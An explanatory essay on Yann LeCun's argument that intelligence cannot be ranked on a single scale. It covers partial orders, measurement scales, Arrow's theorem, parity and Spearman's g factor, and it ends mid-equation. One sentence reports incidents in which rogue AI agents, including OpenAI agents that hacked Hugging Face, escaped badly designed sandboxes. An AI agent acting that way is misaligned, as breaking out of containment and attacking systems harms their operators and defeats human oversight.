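# Can intelligence be ranked on one scale? Yann LeCun's argument and the replies to it

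## What LeCun claims

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to develop a different kind of AI.

Many discussions of AI's future treat intelligence as a quantity that machines have more of each year. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 essay, gives two examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner ranked successive GPT models by school grade, from preschooler to smart high schooler. LeCun rejects this view. He holds that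 no single number can capture intelligence, that every intelligent system, including people, is good at only a tiny part of what a system could be good at, and that superintelligence will not arrive on a particular day.

### The terms

In this debate, a task is any work on which someone can judge a system's performance, such as adding two numbers, clearing a dinner table, or proving a theorem. A skill is the ability to do a task, or a family of similar tasks, well. The problem space is the set of all tasks that anyone could in principle give a system, including those no person would ever think of.

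A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that first learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A world model is a system's internal model of how its surroundings change. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, describes it as taking the state of the world at one moment and an action under consideration, and returning the state at the next moment. A system with a good world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions internally and choosing one that leads to its goal.

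Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts the definitions by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. These may be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain that matters. Neither term has an agreed threshold, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) points out.

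### Seven years of statements

LeCun gave much of the argument in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, available as AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He disliked the term AGI because it implies that human intelligence is general, when in his view it is "nothing like general". As a thought experiment, he imagined a surgeon cutting the optic nerve, which carries about a million fibres from each eye, and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres into a fixed random order. The brain would still receive every signal, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would now reach distant, unconnected parts of the visual cortex, which mostly links cells that lie close together. LeCun was sure that even someone who had the operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people do. Human vision depends on an assumption, built into the brain's wiring, that nearby points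 in the world belong together. He added that the cortex can compute only a tiny share of the possible yes-or-no rules for sorting the signals on those fibres.

LeCun argued that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot imagine tasks outside their own comprehension. He compared their position to that of someone studying a gas, who knows a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, but not the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call that ignorance entropy, or heat. The motion of the molecules may have a great deal of structure that humans are not wired to perceive.

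When LeCun spoke to Lex Fridman again in March 2024, he said that nobody can measure intelligence "with a single number" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Humans are smarter than orangutans in some ways, he said, but orangutans are smarter in many of the domains that matter for surviving in a forest. He defined intelligence as a collection of skills together with an ability to acquire new skills efficiently. Different creatures and machines have different skills and find different things easy to learn, and the space of skills has a great many dimensions, so in his view one cannot say that one of them is more intelligent than another. He allowed that IQ approximately measures something among humans, because humans are fairly uniform. He also said that the idea of somebody discovering the secret of AGI and switching on a machine that has it comes from Hollywood, and he dismissed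 it.

At a conference in Paris in February 2025, LeCun called AGI a misnomer and said that Meta instead spoke of advanced machine intelligence, or AMI, which its researchers pronounced like the French word for "friend". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his remarks. In December 2025, he again argued against the idea of general intelligence on the Information Bottleneck podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that month that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

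The fullest written version of the argument is a February 2026 paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They argue that evolution tuned people for the skills needed to survive in the physical world, and that people cannot see the abilities outside that range. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Carlsen is far better than other people, but it is not hard to write a program that beats him easily, so they conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They also argue that engineers should make AI specialised too, with one system to fold proteins and another to fold laundry, a point LeCun had made less prominent in the interviews with Fridman. They propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which emphasises how fast a system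 learns.

According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), LeCun wrote on LinkedIn in May 2026 that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills, and that current LLMs are not intelligent by that standard. This definition leaves out the skills a system already has, which his 2024 definition had included.

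In his statements of autumn 2026, LeCun mostly responded to other people's alarm or excitement. On 1 October Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain AI agents, for a string of incidents with rogue agents, including the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. In Seoul on 12 October he argued that AI evolves gradually in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said there that current AI mostly replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

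On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Elon Musk called the proof a feat of superintelligence on 21 November. The next day he declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. LeCun replied within hours that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", because cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and the industry has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old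 does with no prior training.

### Four claims and how they connect

LeCun tends to make the following claims in one breath, but they are different claims.

1. Intelligence is not a scalar, that is, a quantity given by one number, on which any two things compare as more, less or equal.
2. Any system, natural or artificial, can handle only a tiny part of the problem space.
3. Human intelligence is specialised, so "general intelligence" is the wrong name for it and for machines that match it.
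4. Superintelligence will come gradually, through many separate advances, and it is not near.

LeCun calls human intelligence specialised mainly because any system can handle only a small share of all possible problems. He told Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence, and he cited the no free lunch theorems. He takes these results in learning theory to mean that any learning system, people included, can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He also gives evidence about people that does not depend on the theorems. A $30 gadget beats most people at chess. Mathematicians once made careers of filling in logarithm tables, which computers now do much better. Symbolic integration, which science fiction used as a test of a robot's intelligence, turned out to be hard for humans and fairly easy for machines.

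LeCun denies that intelligence is a scalar because there are many kinds of skill and different minds find different things easy, as with the orangutan. This argument does not depend on how much of the problem space each mind covers. Two systems could each cover a small part of it and still be ranked, if one did everything the other did and did it better.

LeCun makes two claims about superintelligence and supports them differently. He argues that it will arrive gradually because many groups are working on many abilities, and the parts (learning from video, memory, reasoning, planning) each take time to develop and more time to combine. He also draws on his denial of a single scale. When Fridman asked in 2024 why people are so optimistic about AGI, LeCun answered that the world is harder than they think and added that, "first of all", intelligence is not a linear thing. His Seoul argument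 is similar, since progress spread over many fields has no single moment when everything jumps. He also uses gradual arrival to argue against fears of catastrophe. He told Fridman that people who expect a catastrophe assume someone will switch on a superintelligent machine with no earlier experience to learn from.

LeCun said in 2024 that superintelligence was a decade away or more, and his reasons concern today's technology. LLMs, he said then, lack four things that intelligent behaviour needs, or have them only in a primitive form: an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He argues that text cannot supply what is missing because it carries too little information, and he supports this with a calculation. In the 2024 version, an LLM trains on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000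 hours and receives some 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much. 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report of 30 November on the Chinese portal Sina, gives newer figures from him: 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, and 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. Both totals are now roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child no longer receives more data than the LLM. LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

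### What he does not deny

LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. He and his co-authors set the field a higher goal, which is to build systems that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. He also told Manyika that he prefers the label "artificial super intelligence" to AGI because it requires no assumptions about the nature of human intelligence. On 15 November 2026 he wrote on X that superintelligent AI will work for people under safety guardrails, as iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026) reported.

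Even if a machine beat every human at everything humans do, LeCun would not call it general, because those tasks are only a small part of the space of possible problems. He also disagrees with much of the industry about how to reach superintelligence, and doubts that making LLMs larger will lead to it. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traces this position back to the start of the ChatGPT era.

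LeCun still compares levels of intelligence. In the 2024 interview, he predicted AI systems about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, which researchers would then make more intelligent step by step. He also described orangutans as almost as smart as people.

### Earlier versions of the view

Others made parts of the argument before LeCun. François Chollet, an AI researcher, wrote that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. His 2019 account of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is the closest to LeCun's. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a mathematical definition of machine intelligence in 2007, used the term "universal" intelligence because they thought human intelligence was too limited to serve as the standard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that chess is easy and walking hard for computers, the reverse of what people find. LeCun often relies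 on this observation.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the idea of superintelligence, granted in 2014 that bats, calculators and chess programs already outperform people in narrow domains. In the passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he added that the deeper issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans in every domain. Doubt about measuring intelligence goes back at least to 1923, when the psychologist Edwin Boring explained the new intelligence tests to readers of the *New Republic*. He wrote that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, must at first be defined as nothing more than the capacity to do well in an intelligence test.

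## What it takes to rank minds on one scale

LeCun argues that because intelligence is a collection of skills, and different minds have different skills, nobody can say which of two minds is more intelligent. Some psychologists would define intelligence differently, but even if LeCun's definition is right, his conclusion does not follow. He would have to add the premise that nobody can compare things that differ in several respects, and that is false. Parcels differ in length, width and height, but a parcel that is longer, wider and taller than another is larger, and a post office can rank all its parcels by a single number, their volume.

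LeCun also conflates a modest conclusion, that no number captures intelligence, with a drastic one, that no two things can be compared in intelligence. Someone who accepts the first can still hold that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a beetle. LeCun's remark in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript that "you cannot compare two things" in this way would rule out that comparison.

### Partial orders and dominance

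A partial order ranks some pairs but not others. It still has to be consistent, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. In a family tree, for example, a woman comes before her granddaughter, but neither of two cousins comes before the other. A ranking is complete if it covers every pair. A scalar always gives a complete ranking, because one of any two different numbers is larger. Conversely, anyone who could consistently rank every pair in a finite list of minds could number them from the bottom up. Whether intelligence is a scalar therefore depends on whether some pairs of minds have no correct ranking.

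The simplest way to rank things with many dimensions is by dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. Suppose three systems attempt two tasks, each scored out of 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
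| C | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 31.25 |

C does worse than A and B on both tasks, so both dominate it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, but a weighted average can rank them. It multiplies each score by a weight for how much the task matters, with the weights summing to one, and adds the results. C comes last under any positive weights. With equal weights, A leads B by 60 to 55, but with a weight of 1/4 on task 1 and 3/4 on task 2, B leads by 52.5 to 45. They tie at 54 when task 1 has a weight of 2/5. The scores don't determine how much each task matters, so someone who wants to know whether A or B is more intelligent must decide that first.

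### What the scores have to mean

An average also assumes something about the scale the scores are on. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, gives only the order, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales, and x′ = ax + b, with a positive, converts one into the other. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so one can change only the unit (x′ = ax) and can meaningfully say that one thing is twice as long as another.

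Dominance requires only ordinal scales, but averaging requires more. Suppose the scores on task 2 only put the systems in order. An examiner could then raise B's 50 to 70 without changing that order, and with equal weights B would lead A by 65 to 60. C would still come last. Interval scales alone do not solve the problem. If the examiner marked task 2 out of 300 instead of 100, B would average 105 and A 90, as if task 2 had three times the weight. To average the scores, one has to know how many points on one task equal a point on the other.

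Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. He wrote that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means from ordinal data. He tolerated the practice because it often leads to useful results, but warned that the means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, but without a zero, nobody can say that one mind is twice as intelligent as another.

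Even a single mental ability may not be a quantity. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, discussed a neglected remark by Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon. Binet wrote that his scale did not, properly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid over one another as lengths can. He called it a classification, "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which for practical purposes was as good as a measure. Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined those words and wrote "meaning?"

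Michell takes Binet to be describing an ordered series whose steps differ in kind. He borrows an example from Immanuel Kant, in which the concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal form an order. What sets humans apart from other primates differs in kind from what sets primates apart from other mammals, so neither difference is larger. Michell argues that a test of mathematical ability works the same way. Each harder item calls for knowledge or strategies that the easier ones did not, and the steps share no common unit. The test can therefore rank people, but their scores do not measure an amount of anything.

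Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, complained that psychometrics, the field that builds and studies mental tests, assumes that the attributes it studies are quantities and rarely treats this as an open question. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh had answered an earlier version of the charge in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological*. They argued that the charge is largely irrelevant to item response theory, a family of models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the item's difficulty. They said these models need probabilities to allow for measurement error. Michell (2012) pointed out that an ordered series with steps of different kinds could also produce answers that fit these models, so a good fit does not show that ability is a quantity.

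Optimists about mental measurement often appeal to the history of temperature. People could at first only rank things as hotter or colder, and scientists took centuries to turn temperature into a quantity. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi concludes that Michell gives these optimists no good reason to despair. Michell identifies an ability with the series of mental states behind correct answers, but optimists need not accept this description, because they may mean something else by "ability". Larroulet Philippi also thinks that it is now up to the optimists to make their case.

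Michell accepts that tests put people in order, so none of this shows that two minds can't be compared. But it does weaken the case for the weighted average. If the scores on each ability only give an order, their average has no fixed meaning, and dominance may be the only comparison left. The problem is greater for those who treat intelligence as a quantity. Larroulet Philippi points out that only a quantitative attribute can be logarithmically related to anything. Sam Altman's formula, in which a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it, therefore holds only if intelligence is quantitative, which Michell denies.

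### How often one mind dominates another

If dominance were the only way to rank minds, and abilities were many and unrelated, hardly any two minds could be ranked. Suppose two systems are equally likely to lead on each of k abilities, with no ties, and the result on each ability is independent of the others. The chance that a given system leads on all k is (1/2)^k. Either system could do this, so the chance that one dominates the other is twice that, or 2^(1−k). That is 1 in 2 for two abilities, 1 in 16 for five, and 1 in 512 for ten. LeCun's space of skills has far more than ten dimensions, so on these assumptions he would be right about almost every pair.

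But abilities may well be related. Suppose one system's lead over another on each of ten abilities is the sum of two parts that vary equally, one specific to that ability and one common to all ten. The leads then have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly. The system leads on all ten only if the common part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all ten specific parts. If the eleven numbers come from the same symmetric distribution, that happens one time in eleven. Either system could be the one that leads, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 in 11, or about 18%, more than 90 times the figure for unrelated abilities. With a correlation of 1, one system always leads on all ten.

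A wide gap between two systems has a similar effect. If one has a 99% chance of leading on each of ten unrelated abilities, it has about a 90% chance of leading on all ten.

How far minds can be ranked on one scale is therefore an empirical question, which we can't settle just by counting dimensions. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise with the g factor. This correlation also makes the choice of weights matter less, because whoever is ahead on some tasks is likely to be ahead on the rest. That helps to explain why IQ can work roughly for humans, as LeCun allows, even if it would fail for a mixed group of people, orangutans and machines.

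However strong the correlations are, one mind does not dominate another if it does worse on even a single task. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals do well and humans do not. If echolocation is on the list of tasks, a person does not dominate a bat. A person also does not dominate a pocket calculator if long division is on the list, yet hardly anyone concludes that the calculator might be as intelligent as the person. People evidently do more than check for dominance when they compare minds.

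### Combining abilities into one ranking

Whether we call someone "healthy", "athletic" or "intelligent" depends on how they do in several respects. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden ask what rule could combine the rankings in each respect into one overall ranking for such words.

The linguist Galit Sassoon suggested that "intelligent" works by counting, so that one person is at least as intelligent as another if the first reaches a set threshold on at least as many dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that two people could then tie even though one is better at everything. Among the three systems above, for example, A and C each pass one task at a threshold of 40, so they count as equally intelligent although A dominates C.

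To find out which rules are possible, D'Ambrosio and Hedden turn to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Its most famous result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. They put dimensions in the place of voters. With a finite number of dimensions and at least three things to rank, the theorem shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

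- The rule uses only the order of things on each dimension. It ignores the size of the gaps and makes no comparisons between one dimension and another.
- It always yields a complete and consistent ranking.
- It works for every possible combination of scores.
- If one thing is better than another on every dimension, it ranks higher overall.
- The ranking of two things depends only on how those two do, whatever happens to a third.
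- No single dimension always decides the result.

If all six conditions governed the word "intelligent", we could say only that one mind was more intelligent than another in some respect, not overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most such words, which people use without trouble, so they look for a condition to give up. One option is to stop requiring the rule to work for every combination of scores, since a person with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning would be very unusual. They reply that weaker versions of this requirement still lead to impossibility. Machines make this option even less attractive, because calculators and chess programs have the lopsided profiles that are rare in people.

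Giving up consistency would allow majority rule, under which the system that leads on more dimensions ranks higher. But majority rule can produce a cycle. Suppose three systems rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on memory; Y, Z, X on reasoning; and Z, X, Y on navigation. Then X beats Y on two abilities, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Giving up completeness would allow dominance, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons leave nearly as many pairs unranked as dominance does.

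The remaining option is to use more than the order on each dimension. If the scores are on interval scales with units that are comparable across tasks, a weighted average meets all the other conditions. If the scores are on ratio scales, one can multiply them instead without comparing units. A then gets 90 × 30 = 2,700 and B gets 60 × 50 = 3,000. A change of unit on either task multiplies both products by the same factor, so B stays ahead. Adding the same scores with equal weights, however, put A ahead. Arrow's theorem therefore blocks a complete ranking of minds only for someone who knows nothing beyond the order on each ability. With more information, many rules become possible, and they disagree.

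The abilities may also be measured on different kinds of scale. A psychologist can count how many digits someone remembers, which gives a ratio scale, while a panel of judges may only be able to put essays in order. Treating both as ordinal loses information, while turning the order of the essays into points adds it arbitrarily. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to show that no plausible rule can combine such scales. Hedden and Nebel (2024) argue in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that the theorem rests on too strict a view of how measurement limits the choice of rule. If they are right, overall rankings remain possible, though the paper offers no method for producing them.

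D'Ambrosio and Hedden tentatively conclude that comparisons such as "more intelligent than" are often vague. On their account, one thing definitely ranks above another if it does so under every acceptable way of combining the dimensions. If the acceptable ways disagree, the ranking is indeterminate. C is definitely less intelligent than A. A is definitely more intelligent than B if task 1 must have at least half the weight, but the comparison is indeterminate if task 1 may have anything from 20% to 80%. This approach ranks many more pairs than dominance does. For example, it ranks a person above a calculator as long as no acceptable weighting puts nearly all the weight on arithmetic.

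### Hard comparisons

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when neither of two things seems better overall, they are often not equal either. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each is better in some respects, and neither is obviously more creative overall. A blog post, *Parity of Value* (2007), sets out the next part of her argument, which imagines a slightly more creative Mozart. If the real Mozart and Michelangelo were exactly equal, the improved Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo. He does not seem to be, so the real Mozart and Michelangelo were not equal.

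The same test works for minds. Suppose neither a particular person nor a particular orangutan is more intelligent than the other. If the orangutan learns to remember one more fruit tree, it becomes slightly more intelligent, but few people would say it was now more intelligent than the person.

Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can still be compared in creativity. Talentlessi, an imagined very bad artist, is clearly less creative than either of them. One can imagine a series of composers, each slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi up to Mozart. Michelangelo is comparable with Talentlessi, and Chang holds that one small step in the series cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart as well. She calls the two "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument resembles the paradox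 of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough of them does. D'Ambrosio and Hedden use a similar series, of people with steadily better cardiovascular health, as evidence that "at least as healthy as" is simply vague. On either view some pairs, such as Talentlessi and Mozart, can clearly be ranked, so neither view supports LeCun's inference from many dimensions to no comparisons at all.

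A comparison must also be made in some respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers hold that a comparison makes no sense until that respect is specified, though the context often makes it clear. In LeCun's orangutan example the respect is survival in the forest, which depends on the body as well as the mind. Long arms and a strong grip account for part of an orangutan's success in the treetops. People also live in the forests of Borneo and Sumatra. If orangutans remember the location of fruit better than those people do, or have some other mental advantage, humans do not dominate them. Otherwise, humans may dominate them. Only studies of what each species can do could settle this.

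### LeCun's own rankings

LeCun ranks minds himself. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he spoke of cat-level machines and nearly human orangutans minutes after saying that nobody can compare two minds. He has also described dog-level AI as a step on the way to human-level AI. His case against catastrophe relies on such comparisons too. In the same interview, Fridman asked him about an AI that could convince anyone of anything. LeCun answered that it would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart. He could not know that if nobody can compare two systems. He might reply that the two would be similar machines competing at a single task, much as IQ compares fairly similar humans. That is reasonable for the assistants, but it does not justify comparing cats, people and machines, which differ much more.

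Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring superhuman adaptable intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills, which raises the same difficulty. Time has a true zero and the same unit for every task, which avoids some of the trouble with test scores, but the tasks still need weights. One system might learn chess in an hour and take a year to learn to fold laundry, while another does the reverse. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks that have utility, but they leave open how to define utility or decide which tasks are important, and until someone does, their measure cannot rank those two systems.

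On the most charitable reading, LeCun claims only that no single ranking covers all minds for all purposes, not that nobody can compare two minds. He can then put a cat below a human without contradicting himself. A cat-level machine would match a cat in the four abilities he thinks LLMs lack, which include memory and planning, and the ladder from cat to dog to human would be a rough partial order based on those abilities. Cats hear better than people, but that would not matter because hearing is not one of the four.

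This reading also reconciles his remarks about orangutans. The choice among reasonable sets of weights changes the order of two minds only when the two are close in intelligence, so an orangutan can be almost as smart as a person overall and smarter in some ways.

The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it gives LeCun a weaker argument against talk of superintelligence. Even if the claim is true, a machine could outrank every human under any reasonable weighting, and LeCun expects machines to match people in all domains.

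## Why human and animal abilities go together

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They have confirmed it so often that hardly anyone disputes it, but they still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for LeCun's argument because it affects whether we should expect the same pattern in animals and machines.

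### Spearman's schoolchildren

For *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman tested 123 people, starting with the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire. He tested each child alone, measuring the smallest difference in pitch, brightness or weight the child could detect. Later he played pairs of tones to 33 boys at a school that mainly prepared boys for Harrow. He compared the results with the children's school marks or with other people's opinions of how intelligent they were.

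These are the correlations he found at the preparatory school. The bottom row comes from a later analysis of his figures.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
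| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |
| Loading on g | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Every correlation is positive, even the one between Classics and telling two notes apart. The correlations fit a simple model in which each score combines one factor common to all six tests with something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the common factor. If two tests share only that factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. For French and maths that is 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66, and Spearman observed 0.67. All fifteen of the model's predictions are within 0.06 of the observed correlations.

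Spearman also tried to correct for measurement errors, which make correlations look weaker than they are. He divided the observed correlation between two things by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ show how well different measurements of each thing agree. At the village school, intelligence and sensory discrimination correlated at 0.38 on average. Different gradings of intelligence correlated with each other at 0.55, and different tests of discrimination at 0.25. The formula then gives slightly more than 1, though a real correlation cannot exceed 1. Spearman averaged this with other estimates to get 1.00, and concluded that intelligence and the senses have exactly the same common element. A few dozen schoolchildren cannot support so exact a conclusion, and he admitted that his law needed far more evidence. He was more careful about what this element was, calling it a "fundamental Function (or group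 of Functions)".

### How factor analysis extracts g

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising many correlated scores with a few variables. Principal component analysis, a close relative, is easier to follow. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person.

For example, four tests might all correlate with one another at 0.5. If the scores are rescaled so that each test has a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean, the total variance is 4. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would increase the variance of the weighted sum. The four tests are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of 1/2.

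The sum of the four scores has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10. The 4 comes from the tests themselves, and the 12 × 0.5 comes from the correlations, because each of the four tests pairs with three others. The first component weights each score by 1/2, which divides the variance by four and leaves 2.5, or 2.5/4 = 62.5% of the total variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, the sum would have a variance of 4 and the component a variance of 1, which is 25% of the total.

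More generally, if k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With few tests, the share can be large even when the correlations are weak.

A component also includes some of what is specific to each test, while factor analysis in the strict sense counts only what the tests share. In the example, each test must have a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, so that any two loadings multiply to 0.5. The common factor then explains 50% of the variance instead of 62.5%. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which uses four tests from a large British health study, reports a similar gap, with 55% for the first component and 40% for the general factor.

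The biologist Stephen Jay Gould claimed that the statistics made g inevitable. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) reject this in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, and they are right that no method can make unrelated tests correlate. But Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that once every correlation is positive, a general factor has to follow. In their view, the statistic g is essentially a more sophisticated way of saying that the tests correlate.

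### How much g explains

The largest survey is John Carroll's *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), which reanalysed more than 460 datasets from seven decades of research. According to Deary and colleagues, the tests correlated positively in every study, including those by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. In each study, a general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, and sometimes more.

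Carroll arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, broader abilities such as memory and speed in the middle, and g at the top. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, a later reanalysis of some of his data, concluded that he had probably found too many abilities in the middle layer, and that almost none of them provided much information beyond g.

Even so, 40% leaves more than half of the differences unexplained. Someone's overall score is a modest guide to how they will do on any one test and a much better guide to their average over many.

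The general factor does not depend much on which tests a psychologist picks, provided they are varied. When a large group of people take two different sets of tests, the g factors from the two sets correlate highly. People tend to keep their place in the ranking, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and at about 80. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at 11 and national examination results at 16, and moderate correlations with performance at work. Scoring 15 IQ points higher in youth is associated with a 20 to 25% lower risk of many illnesses and of death over the following decades.

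A single score describes people less well when their overall ability is very high. Kovacs and Conway cite evidence that correlations between tests are lower among people with higher overall ability. Two people with very high IQs are therefore more likely to have different strengths, and a psychologist can learn more from a profile of their separate abilities than from their total scores.

### One cause or many

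Spearman came to think of g as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers proposed that it was the speed of nerve signals, brain size or the capacity of working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. If one such property helped with every task, test scores would correlate. But after a century of work, researchers still don't agree on what the property is, and at least three other explanations could account for the correlations without it.

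The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the first of these in 1916. He suggested that the mind has a great many independent processes and that each test uses a sample of them. If there are 100 equally important processes and each test adds up a random half of them, two tests will share about 25 of the 50 processes each uses, so they will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, as in the example above. With ten such tests, the first component would account for 55% of the variance. Yet a particular process has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being used in all ten tests, so probably no process would be common to them all.

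Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of g, objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should sample few processes. They also pointed out that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the tests are similar, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) doubt that all of these findings are robust. They also think some sampling is unavoidable, since nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing.

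The second explanation is mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) introduced it with an analogy. An ecologist who surveys several lakes might find that those with clean water tend to have more fish and more kinds of plants. The plants, fish and water affect one another, so she would not need to assume a hidden "lake quality" that causes all of this. Similarly, a better memory helps a child find better strategies, which make the memory more efficient.

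Their model borrows its equation from population biology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

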